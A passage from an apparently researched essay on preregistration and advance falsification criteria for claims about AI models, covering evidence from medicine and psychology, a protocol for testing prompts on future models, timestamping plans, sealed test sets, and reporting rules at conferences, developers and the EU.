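2. Register the final prompts, settings, data, statistical test and treatment of unusable answers. Also register which future models are eligible, precisely enough that an outsider could decide whether a new release qualifies.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

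Eligibility criteria can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The registration also states when to abandon a model and move to the next, for example if more than half its answers are unusable. This validity gate was needed in the study's own trial, where one Google model gave no usable results.

For that trial, the team chose two tasks in which the effect was absent. One was to identify AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. The other was to decide which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the later day should have fewer about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

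On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the first task and 32 of 44 failed in the second. The team also followed its own protocol, registering the plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, only one did so on Grok 4.20.

With 100 diaries, a model that guessed at random would score at least 53% about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable diary scores (24%) reached that threshold, and 27% of the prompts that reached it (the "hacks") did so again on the next model. So a prompt that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. Many of these hacks may have been luck, and testing the same model on new diaries would have exposed this. In the review task, 12% of all scores reached the threshold but 26% of hacks carried over,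 so some prompts did mislead more than one model.

Neither result undermines the protocol, which is meant to stop researchers from benefiting from such a search, whatever makes it succeed. Using a newer model would not be enough on its own, since four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one combination that produced a false effect. The team also created real effects by resampling the diaries, and the next model detected them about as often as a second test of the same model did. A researcher who registers on a random date would wait a median of about ten days for the next model.

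An emergent ability can appear, improve or vanish between model generations, whereas the correct answers in a labelling task, such as counting the calories in a diary, stay the same. Developers may also train a behaviour away after reading about it, or the new model may have learned from published discussions of the test. So a failure to replicate the finding on the next model doesn't by itself show that the original finding was wrong. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by registering a second test, with new prompts, on the original model.

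| Original model, new prompts | Next model | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The finding holds in both models |
| Effect | No effect | The finding was real, but it was specific to one model or has since changed |
| No effect | Effect | The original evidence was weak, and the new model may have gained the ability |
| No effect | No effect | The original result was probably an artifact of its prompts or of chance |

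If the claim is that a phenomenon grows with capability, the registration should also state a direction and a size. Lindsey observed that the two most capable models he tested, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best overall, and suggested that introspection may improve with general ability. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Each of these could have falsified a registered prediction that every new Opus model would beat 20% at a fixed layer and strength, with new words. Outsiders could make such a prediction only for open models, so a list of eligible models has to specify the access the test requires.

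### Seen once, reproducible, general

Researchers could give a claim about a finished model one of three labels, depending on which tests it has passed. The numbers below are a proposal, and a claim with serious consequences might need larger ones.

| Label | Minimum evidence | What it justifies saying |
|---|---|---|
| Seen once | A named model version, the full prompt and transcript, a record of any human help, the number of attempts including failures, and a comparison without the supposed cause | "This model did this under these conditions." |
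| Reproducible | Fresh samples on at least 20 new prompts chosen by a rule fixed beforehand; five successes in five new runs if fine-tuning is involved; a second team that adds a control of its own | "This model, or this training recipe, does this at roughly this rate." |
| General | All of the above in at least five model families named in advance, including one model released after the registration, with every failure reported | "Models of this kind usually do this." |

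Five successes in five fine-tuning runs imply a success rate of at least 55%, so the second label means the effect occurs more often than not. The same calculation is less reliable for five model families, because developers train on overlapping data and copy each other's methods.

Emergent misalignment from insecure code is close to "reproducible" in GPT-4o, based on work by two teams and a preregistered set of questions, though the effect is much smaller than the headline suggested. It isn't general, given the results in the 12 open models. There is a better case that misalignment from reckless medical advice is general, but all 12 results come from one laboratory and a test that resembles the training data.

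Researchers observed self-correction in R1-Zero, but the claim that reinforcement learning created it doesn't qualify for even the first label, because the base model used for comparison already corrected itself.

The label for an introspection claim depends on how the claim is worded. The claim "Some large models report that something is unusual after an injection" is close to reproducible, since separate teams have found this in Llama and Qwen models. The claim "Models can name the injected thought" has much weaker support. Lindsey's figure for Opus 4.1 was 20%, and 18% with a different prompt, but no second team has been able to test that model.

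## Does committing in advance improve research?

Registering a plan and training extra models both take time, so it matters whether they make research more reliable. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have registered studies for much longer than in machine learning. Registered and unregistered studies in those fields can have very different results, but registration is hardly ever the only difference between them.

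### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They counted a trial as a success if the treatment significantly improved the primary outcome, the main result the trial was meant to measure.

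| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |

The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and required investigators to declare their primary and secondary outcomes. Before then, a team could measure many things and present the most successful one as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found some evidence that this freedom had affected how many trials reported success. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If every team had chosen its main result afterwards, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000. The number might have been lower because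 some teams would have kept their original outcome anyway.

The philosopher Maziarz cites these trials in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* as evidence that registries reduce publication bias, the tendency for null results to stay unpublished. But Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them get published. If registration caused the drop, it probably did so by stopping teams from switching outcomes.

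Registration may not have caused the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin state that their design cannot show whether it did. None of the early trials were registered and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and that NHLBI had become more involved in running the trials. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones.

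The trials also differed in what they measured, but this doesn't explain the drop. In 16 of the 30 early trials and 4 of the 25 later ones, the primary outcome was something like blood pressure, weight or artery width, which may be easier to improve than rates of death or heart attack. Among trials that counted deaths or other clinical events, 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

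Investigators may also have declared their outcomes partway through a trial. "Registered" here means registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 registered trials had received funding before the registry opened. The 8% rate is also not typical of large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials from across medicine, and 33 of them (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

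### Registered reports in psychology

In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

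A short calculation shows that 96% is implausibly high. Let t be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let w be the power of the studies, meaning the chance that a study detects a real effect. With the usual 5% significance level,

share of positive results = t · w + (1 − t) · 0.05

If half the hypotheses are true, power is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%, the expected share of positive results is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 43%. Even if every hypothesis were true, the expected share would be only 80%. To reach 96% without selective publication or flexible analysis, psychologists would need to test almost only true hypotheses and run studies that almost always detect true effects. It is far more likely that one of those practices explains the figure.

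This is good evidence of a problem in the ordinary literature, but weaker evidence that registration solves it. Researchers may choose the registered format for ideas they already doubt. The format also combines registration with two changes that an ordinary preregistration doesn't include: reviewers can improve the design, and the journal promises to publish a null result.

Another comparison left out registered reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation, but they did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. Two earlier comparisons had found gaps of 15 and 18 percentage points in the share of positive results, but both counted registered reports as preregistered studies. A journal's promise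 to publish a study whatever its results may therefore matter more than preregistration.

Ordinary preregistration has less effect partly because many researchers don't follow their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an audit of research that records electrical activity in the brain. Of 92 published studies with a preregistration or registered report, only 15 had fully followed the plan. On average, the papers matched 60% of the registered details. Peter Clayson, who led the audit, doesn't suspect fraud and thinks busy researchers give small deviations a low priority.

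The level of detail seems to matter too. Maziarz cites a 2024 study in which Brodeur and colleagues analysed nearly 16,000 test statistics from economics and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce p-hacking. A registration without such a plan leaves most of the choices open, so it may change little.

### A paper on rigour that the journal retracted

In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published what looked like direct evidence in *Nature Human Behaviour* that committing in advance improves research. Four laboratories had each chosen some of their own new findings, 16 in total, and tested them with large samples, preregistration and open materials. They then tried to replicate the findings, and by their measure 86% of the replications succeeded. The Center for Open Science's *the reforms are working* said that rigorous practices "are indeed associated with high replicability".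 The centre promotes preregistration, and its executive director, Brian Nosek, led one of the four laboratories.

For comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55% succeeded. The gap between 86% and 55% may not be due to the rigorous practices, because the four laboratories selected which of their findings to submit and may have picked ones that were easy to replicate. They also had no control group of similar findings tested without those practices. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer made this criticism in a draft quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). They argued that an observational design could not support the laboratories' causal claim.

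The two critics also found that no registered plan included the main analysis, although the paper stated that all its analyses were preregistered. In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, Jessica Hullman (2023) describes searching the project's public files herself. She found a 2018 plan for an analysis that ended up in the appendix and a 2019 plan listing exploratory analyses that the paper never used. Neither described how the team would measure replicability. This mattered because the paper used an unusual definition, which counted any significant result in the predicted direction as a success and included laboratories' replications of their own findings.

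According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer's published critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the project originally set out to study something else, the "decline effect", which is the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon can make it weaker. Protzko and colleagues had told reviewers that they designed the project with both questions in mind. The journal retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice, which Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" as one reason. Hullman had served as a reviewer in the investigation and supported the retraction.

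The retraction removes some evidence for rigorous practices, but it isn't evidence that they fail. The critics could show the mismatch only because the plans were public and dated. The episode does more to undermine the idea that readers can trust the word "preregistered" without opening the plan. In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman added that many published papers have similar faults and never face this much scrutiny.

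A fairer test would randomly assign research teams to register their plans or not, then count how many of each group's claims survived independent replication. Counting positive results would not be enough, because registration could reduce them just by attracting studies of doubtful ideas.

### What is known in machine learning

Machine learning researchers normally fit a model on training data, choose between versions on validation data, and measure the final performance once on a separate test set, a safeguard that psychology lacks. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this still leaves too many choices open. They cite an earlier study, led by Hofman, of how widely people share social media posts. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because very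 few posts do. When predicting the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could report the first result and leave out the second without misusing the test set.

Their template therefore has two stages. Before training any model, researchers register the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metric and the simpler methods they will compare against. Before opening the test set, they register the final model and its settings, declare whether they have already seen the test data, and list any changes to the original plan. They can try any number of model types between the two stages.

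Hofman and colleagues tried the template on six PhD students in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers about their behaviour, and could choose among 12 questions in the data as the measure of depression. The researchers had to remind several of them to commit to a specific choice. Five of the six students saw benefits in the template.

When asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three of the six students described reusing the test data, such as by changing the model's settings and testing it again. This would bias the reported score unless they disclosed it. They had just filled in a form meant to prevent this, which suggests that a form without training may not be enough.

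One student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean and later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan. The commitment changed the student's behaviour, but it also led the student to use a method they considered worse, even though the template allows changes as long as researchers report them.

The study had no control group, and the researchers were present to correct mistakes, so it tests whether people can use the template, not whether the template makes results more reliable. Thomas and colleagues ran a trial in which analysts committed to prompts before the next language model came out. This trial comes closer to measuring an effect, but it could not separate the benefit of committing in advance from the benefit of using a new model.

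Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much a researcher could change a result by searching through versions of an experiment. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. She varied the model, the prompt, the question, the size of the irrelevant number and the treatment of extreme answers, which gave 2,430 versions. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could therefore pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro did not test whether her own registration template reduces this danger.

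### Does registration discourage discovery?

Many findings about AI systems began when somebody noticed something odd, and critics worry that requiring researchers to state their plans in advance would discourage such discoveries. The usual reply is that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the result as exploratory. One student in Hofman and colleagues' study feared that the registration template would have prevented an earlier project on transformers, then realised that the project had been exploratory and needed no registration.

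That reply could still imply that exploratory work is second-rate. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) challenges this implication, along with the popular rule against using the same data twice. In *the torture of straw men*, a defender of preregistration responded that he had advocated similar claims but not these. The disagreement is partly about wording, and a careful exploratory analysis can be better than a careless registered one.

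A hypothesis stated before an experiment can deserve more confidence than one chosen afterward, even when the data are the same. Suppose there are 1,024 possible hypotheses about what causes a jump in a model's performance, and an experiment rules out all but ten. One researcher picks one of the ten after seeing the results. With nothing else to go on, that hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true. Another researcher named a single hypothesis before the experiment, and it survived. A random guess would survive only about 1% of the time (10 out of 1,024), so this researcher probably had a good reason for choosing it.

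The argument holds only if the second researcher made one guess. If they had privately tried 100 hypotheses, the chance that at least one would survive by luck would be over 60%. A registration helps by showing which guess came first, but only if readers can also find out how many others there were.

Registered tests can also lead to discoveries. *Natural Ungrokking* found an asymmetry between destroying and restoring a rule because a registered prediction failed. Without the prediction, the failed attempts to restore the rule might have looked like an experiment that hadn't worked.

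### When an experiment costs a dollar

In 2023 Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration makes little sense for experiments on language models. Vaccaro quotes their reasoning that if an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, it is hard to see what registering it would achieve. Anyone who doubts the result can run it again.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can afford to try many versions of an experiment in search of a result. At Horton's prices, all 2,430 versions of her anchoring experiment would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. If there were no real effect and each version had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 120 would be significant. The author could publish one of these with all its code, and everyone who ran the code would get the same answer without seeing the experiments the author left out.

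Vaccaro also points out that researchers who summarise existing studies can very easily redo their analysis, yet their field widely endorses registering the analysis plan in advance. Easy reruns offer good protection when critics change the prompts and models instead of repeating the original ones. But this leaves the work to people who have less to gain from it and don't know what the original researchers tried.

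Another version of the objection is that registering a machine-learning experiment reveals little because the result is rarely in doubt. In an online discussion, one AI researcher argued that almost all such experiments give the same result when someone reruns the code with new seeds. Readers need to know whether the finding carries over to different settings, and a registered experiment would usually be too similar to the earlier ones to test that.

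The point about different settings is right, and a registration should include several settings if the claim is meant to be general. The split results of Zhao and colleagues and of Ootani show that the premise about seeds is less reliable for emergence claims. The argument from low cost also fails for large training runs.

When experiments are cheap, researchers can also search for a result first and then register the one that worked, which Thomas and colleagues tried to prevent. Vaccaro's template asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried during development. She acknowledges that a dishonest researcher can lie, but lying on a dated record is riskier than not mentioning the search.

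### Registering the plan most likely to succeed

Maziarz raises a harder problem, because it arises even if everyone is honest and follows a perfect plan. Results often depend on small, defensible design choices, and journals reward findings that differ from earlier ones. Researchers therefore have a reason to register whichever design seems most likely to give a new answer, a practice he calls "pre-hacking". For example, a team testing a drug could choose a sugar pill as the placebo instead of one that mimics the drug's side effects. Patients who notice side effects may then guess they received the real drug and report feeling better.

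A team can preregister a metric that it already expects to favor its view. In the dispute over emergent abilities, a team that wants to report a jump could register exact match on long answers, while one that wants to deny it could register edit distance. Each team would know roughly what result to expect. Both could follow their plans exactly, hide nothing, and publish preregistered papers with opposite conclusions.

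Chance makes this worse when many teams study the same question. If 20 teams each run one honest test, at the 5% level, of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A registry helps readers count the teams that found no effect, but only if those teams also registered, and Maziarz doubts that the count would be enough when the designs differ.

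One answer is to register several designs instead of one. Vaccaro suggests listing the models, prompts and settings in advance, along with a rule for combining the results, and then reporting all the results. For an emergence claim, the two sides could agree on a list of metrics and on what each would concede depending on the results. The list could still be biased, but it is easier to criticise than a single choice because readers can see what is missing. Maziarz himself recommends analysing data in many ways, or focusing on effects large enough to survive changes of design.

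His argument shows that registration alone cannot produce a consistent literature. Registration may still be useful, since he concludes from his own review of the evidence that it makes p-hacking harder. Pre-hacking is also more limited than searching after the fact, because the researcher has to guess which design will work.

### A bad plan, faithfully followed

Registration can't improve a bad idea. Researchers could register a study of telepathy as carefully as a study of memory, and for 17 years a parapsychology journal did review plans before results. Gelman thinks preregistration can make good science better but can't make bad science good. He thinks it helps indirectly, because bad ideas produce impressive results less often when researchers can't adjust the analysis.

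Hofman and colleagues note that their template would not catch some mistakes, such as registering a metric that has little to do with success in practice or testing a model on unrepresentative data. The table divides mistakes in emergence claims the same way, by whether committing in advance would catch them.

| Problem | Effect of registration | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The authors report only the metric or model that shows a jump | Readers can see what is missing | Someone who compares the paper with the plan |
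| The authors lower the threshold after seeing the scores | The dated plan exposes the change | A rule about who may approve changes |
| The registered metric creates a jump on its own | None, since the authors follow the plan and report an artifact | Working out beforehand how the metric responds to gradual improvement |
| The causal explanation is wrong but predicts the right result | None, and the successful prediction may make it more convincing | A control for which the rival explanations predict different results |
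| All the runs share a programming error | None | A second team with its own code |

The first two problems are about honesty and memory, and a dated record deals with them fairly well. Solving the others requires knowledge of the subject. Writing a plan may still help a little, because researchers have to think about the metric before they are attached to a result. But it can also make a poor study look rigorous, which is Hullman's main worry about such reforms.

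### How a strict criterion can reject a true claim

Even when researchers are honest and their metric is sound, a true claim can fail its advance criteria by bad luck. Suppose a team claims that most models of a certain size acquire an ability, and 80% of them do. The team can afford five training runs and, to look rigorous, promises to withdraw the claim unless all five succeed. The chance of five successes is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the team would withdraw a true claim about two times out of three.

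A looser threshold solves this but lets more false claims through. The table compares several criteria, assuming a success rate of 80% for a true claim and 40% for a false one.

| Criterion | True claim rejected | False claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 runs succeed | 67% | 1% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 26% | 9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 6% | 32% |
| At least 7 of 10 | 12% | 5% |
| At least 13 of 20 | 3% | 2% |

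No threshold keeps both errors low with five runs, but one does with 20. The danger is greatest when researchers use few runs and require perfect results, which may seem like a way to make up for having so few.

In Ootani's comparison of processors, 86 of 100 seeds grokked on the CPU. At that rate, a preregistered requirement that ten out of ten new runs grok would go unmet 78% of the time, while a requirement that at least seven grok would go unmet only about 4% of the time.

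Before registering a criterion, researchers can calculate the risk of wrongly dropping the claim and the risk of wrongly keeping it. They should publish both with the criterion. Which error matters more depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model has acquired a dangerous ability, wrongly dropping it could be worse than wrongly keeping it for a few more months. If the claim would lead other laboratories to spend a year on follow-up work, wrongly keeping it may be worse.

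The stated consequence of failing a criterion also needs careful wording. Four successes in five runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 0.38 to 0.96 for the success rate, which hardly refutes the claim that most runs succeed. A team that fails its own criterion with this result should stop saying that it has established the claim, but it has no grounds for saying that the claim is false.

A plan can allow for such cases with a third verdict, "undecided", and a rule for what happens next. Vaccaro's template permits such staged designs if the researchers fix the rules beforehand. For example, a team could stop after five runs if two or fewer succeed, and otherwise train 15 more and require at least 13 successes across all 20. The team would use the extra computing time only on claims that still had a reasonable chance of being true.

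## Who could require advance criteria, and how they would be checked

A plan with staged thresholds reassures readers only if they can confirm that it was written before the results. Conferences, journals, AI developers, funders and governments could all require such plans, but they would need to decide what counts as proof of timing and who checks it.

### What a date can prove

The weakest record is a file on the researcher's own computer. It may protect an honest researcher against hindsight bias, but it proves nothing to anyone else, since the owner can change both the file and its date.

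Many machine learning researchers instead put the plan in a public code repository. Git, the usual software for tracking changes to code, saves each version as a dated "commit". But the date comes from the author's own computer, and the author can rewrite the repository's history later. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, relied on such commits and acknowledges this weakness. Lu suggests adding cryptographic signatures or using an outside timestamping service where readers may suspect cheating. The timestamp matters more here because a signature shows who made a commit but not when.

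Researchers who want to keep a plan secret can publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. When the researchers release the plan, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

| Record | What it shows | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
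| Private file | Nothing to outsiders | Change the file or its date |
| Public commit | The exact wording, with a date that is reliable only if someone independent recorded it | Set the clock back or rewrite the history |
| Published hash | The plan existed in this form when the hash came out | Publish many hashes and reveal one plan |
| Third-party registry | The same, with a date and a stored copy that the author does not control | Register many plans and, where the registry allows it, keep most of them private |
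| Reviewed plan | Independent readers also found the test reasonable | Run the experiment before submitting the plan |

A researcher with five yes-or-no predictions could easily write a plan for each of the 32 possible combinations of answers (2⁵), publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the plan whose predictions were all correct. A registry can make this harder by displaying how many plans each author has registered, though a cheat could open several accounts. Reviewing the plans is a better defence, because somebody would have to read all 32.

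None of these records can show that the experiment had not already been run. This matters less in medicine, where a trial can take years and can't be quickly completed in secret beforehand. Lu's registration files for two experiments are dated 14 May 2026, and both experiments were finished by about ten that evening, after less than 20 minutes of computing each. This is no reason to suspect Lu, but a timestamp could not have ruled out an earlier, unrecorded attempt.

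Researchers can't run a test before registering it if the test depends on something that doesn't exist yet. This can be the next commercial model, as in the protocol of Thomas and colleagues. For small networks, researchers could take their seeds from a random number made public after the registration date, such as a lottery draw. They might still have tried other seeds before registering, but not the ones the test uses.

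### A test set that opens once

Test data can also be locked away. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) studied whether networks trained on simulated fluid flow organise their internal representations around physical quantities such as energy. In two of the three studies, the software opened the test data only for the final evaluation script, and only if the preregistration was in the repository and unchanged. Modgil also committed hashes of the trained networks beforehand, so nobody could swap in a better one after seeing the scores.

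The last study looked for two "dials" inside a network, one that controls the overall strength of the flow and one that controls how its energy is divided between large and small swirls. The plan required both dials in at least four of five new networks. Only three had both, so the verdict was "partially supported", the label the plan had assigned to that outcome. A secondary rule for finding the second dial had worked in the two networks where the main rule failed, so accepting either rule would have given five out of five. Modgil reports this but gives it no weight, because accepting either rule allows each network two attempts.

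The tests needed networks trained from new seeds as well as sealed data. In an earlier study, networks from the exploratory stage would have passed one of the registered tests on the sealed data, but newly trained networks failed it.

The lock also limits follow-up checks. One of the three successful networks might have depended on a late processing step that removed a constant offset from the output. Checking this on the sealed data would have meant opening it a second time, so Modgil checked only the exploratory data and left the question unanswered for the sealed data.

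This kind of lock protects against temptation more than fraud. Modgil controlled both the lock and the simulator that generated the data, and could have disabled the lock or rerun the simulator in private. Giving the test data to an outsider would prevent this. The method takes little compute. The whole project, including the exploratory work, took about 70 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### One prediction across several papers

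A sealed test set doesn't stop researchers from running several projects and publishing the one that worked. Lu addressed this with one prediction that covered five planned papers, each using an idea from solid-state physics to compress language models.

In an insulator, the influence of one electron on another falls off exponentially with distance. If attention heads behaved similarly, developers could drop most long-distance connections with little loss. Lu predicted that most heads in small models would behave this way, and set numerical thresholds for the experiments in public files.

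The results missed the thresholds by a wide margin. One method was expected to remove 55–75% of certain weights without much harm, but it removed only about 5%. Another was to be dropped if ignoring distant words raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5% or more, and perplexity rose by 96%. For a third, the predicted correlation was at least 0.65, but the measured one was 0.016. Lu shelved all five ideas, one of them before any experiment because other researchers had already published an equivalent method. The joint prediction also saved money. A further project that needed rented computers was to go ahead only if at least 80% of heads fitted the prediction. Fewer did, so Lu postponed it.

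Readers can also see how many attempts there were. Lu's public catalogue lists 18 finished studies, 17 of them negative. A researcher who published only the other one would have looked far more successful.

But a joint prediction doesn't protect against an error that several papers share. One registered check compared measurements from two of the papers and passed with a correlation of 0.52. Lu later found that, on average, 84% of the positions in the data for one measurement were padding, which is filler with no text. Without the padding, the correlation was 0.05.

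Automatic enforcement also failed. Lu had a program that was supposed to block any manuscript without an earlier registration. In September 2026, Lu found that no settings file activated it and found no evidence that it had ever run. Turning it on would not have helped, because the part that searched for numerical claims found none in the manuscript and interpreted "50K tokens" as a temperature in kelvin.

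### What machine learning conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop in 2020 where reviewers assessed experimental plans before any results existed. The workshop ran again in 2021, but the main conference did not adopt the format. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe the workshops as small initiatives with few submissions, and note that AI venues do not require preregistration.

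The main conference relies on a checklist that authors submit with their papers. The only question on statistics in the 2021 version was whether authors reported error bars, for example across random seeds. In 2023 the organisers broadened the question to include other information about statistical significance. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) thinks the original question was reasonable because it helps distinguish stable results from wildly variable ones, but he dislikes the growth in statistical rules since.

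Authors can answer "no" if they justify it. The instructions reproduced in *Paper information checklist* give computing cost as an acceptable reason for omitting error bars. The checklist was still in use in 2026, when NeurIPS reminded reviewers in one of its tracks that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. This leniency is understandable, but it exempts the expensive single runs behind many emergence claims. Error bars also don't show when the authors chose their metric, so a team that tried five metrics and reported one could answer every question about error bars truthfully.

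NeurIPS is trying out an official track for replications at its 2026 meeting. According to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the conference welcomes both successful and failed replications. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and must concern claims published in 2025 or later, so a new replication of the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities would not qualify.

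Authors can also submit a paper as a "negative result", but NeurIPS tells reviewers to hold these papers to a high standard. The result has to contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. A study that overturned a famous emergence claim might qualify, but a paper reporting that a team dropped its own new claim after a failed test usually wouldn't, because nobody else believed the claim yet.

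The general reviewing criteria for 2026 cover quality, clarity, significance and originality. They don't direct reviewers to check whether the authors fixed their hypothesis, metric or threshold in advance.

### A track for refutations

In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and 13 co-authors proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. The group includes all three authors of the paper that called emergent abilities a possible mirage. (Their proposal is also titled *Position*, but it is a different paper from the 2023 critique of claims about language models.)

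Some researchers argue that machine learning conferences cannot correct mistakes as journals can. A conference has no editorial board that can withdraw a paper after acceptance, and usually no way to attach a correction, so correcting mistakes is left to the original authors. Better reviewing is unlikely to solve the problem. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, and reviewers get a few weeks to examine papers whose flaws may take much longer to find and demonstrate.

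Critics therefore turn to social media or less prominent publications. One critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, has 2% as many citations as the original. Another researcher found that a new training method had looked good only because the older method was badly tuned in the comparison. He reported this only on Twitter because he believed the field would not value a publication about it.

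The proposed track would use ordinary peer review, in which the criticized authors could take part, and would probably begin with a pilot. Schaeffer and his co-authors preferred "refutations" to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and technically correct while the story around it is misleading. The dispute over emergent abilities was largely of this kind, since both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about how to interpret them. The conference published the proposal, *Position*, among its 2025 position papers. The 2026 replication track covers only part of the proposed track's scope, because a submission's main subject must be reproducibility, replicability or generalizability.

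Kill criteria would make a refutations track easier to run. A critic could test for the result that the authors had said would refute their claim, and reviewers would have less to argue about when deciding whether the refutation counted. Critics should also register their tests, since they too can search through metrics for the answer they want.

### Reports by AI developers

Developers publish many claims about the largest models in their own reports, which conference rules do not cover. STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria. For each one, a report earns half a point if it includes the minimum information and a full point if it also includes all or most of the rest.

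Naming the evidence that would have changed the conclusion earns half a point on the falsification criterion mentioned earlier, and also saying whether the developer had registered it earns the full point. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example in which a developer tells the British and American government AI institutes, before testing, that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that the model scores above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

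The example works well because it specifies how the separate results combine. But as the criterion is worded, a developer could get full credit for admitting that it had registered nothing, since STREAM grades the reporting and not the evaluation.

Three of the standard's creators, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), later applied it to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they found that none of the reports gave concrete falsification conditions. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its overall verdict. Three reports from that period are weak evidence about current practice, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting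 was becoming more detailed.

Their comparison also shows why a condition has to specify the answer format. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, o3 and OpenAI's earlier model o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The condition "o3 beats o1 by at least five points" would have been false in the easier format and true in the harder one. (SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report.)

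Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, which they would be free to revise. They do not want to force developers into rigid thresholds while the science of evaluation is so young. Such a set is weaker than a kill criterion because the developer promises nothing, but outsiders could still see when a developer had changed its mind and ask why.

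If the details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, an independent evaluator could hold the plan and check whether the developer followed it. SecureBio already assesses some models before release and has published its own reports on them. An evaluator that depends on developers for access may be reluctant to embarrass them, so it would be useful for a government body to hold the plan too.

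### Funders and governments

The European Union has the beginnings of a system for requiring and checking advance criteria. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must give its AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office could ask for falsification conditions before testing starts and compare them with that report. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models began on 2 August 2026.

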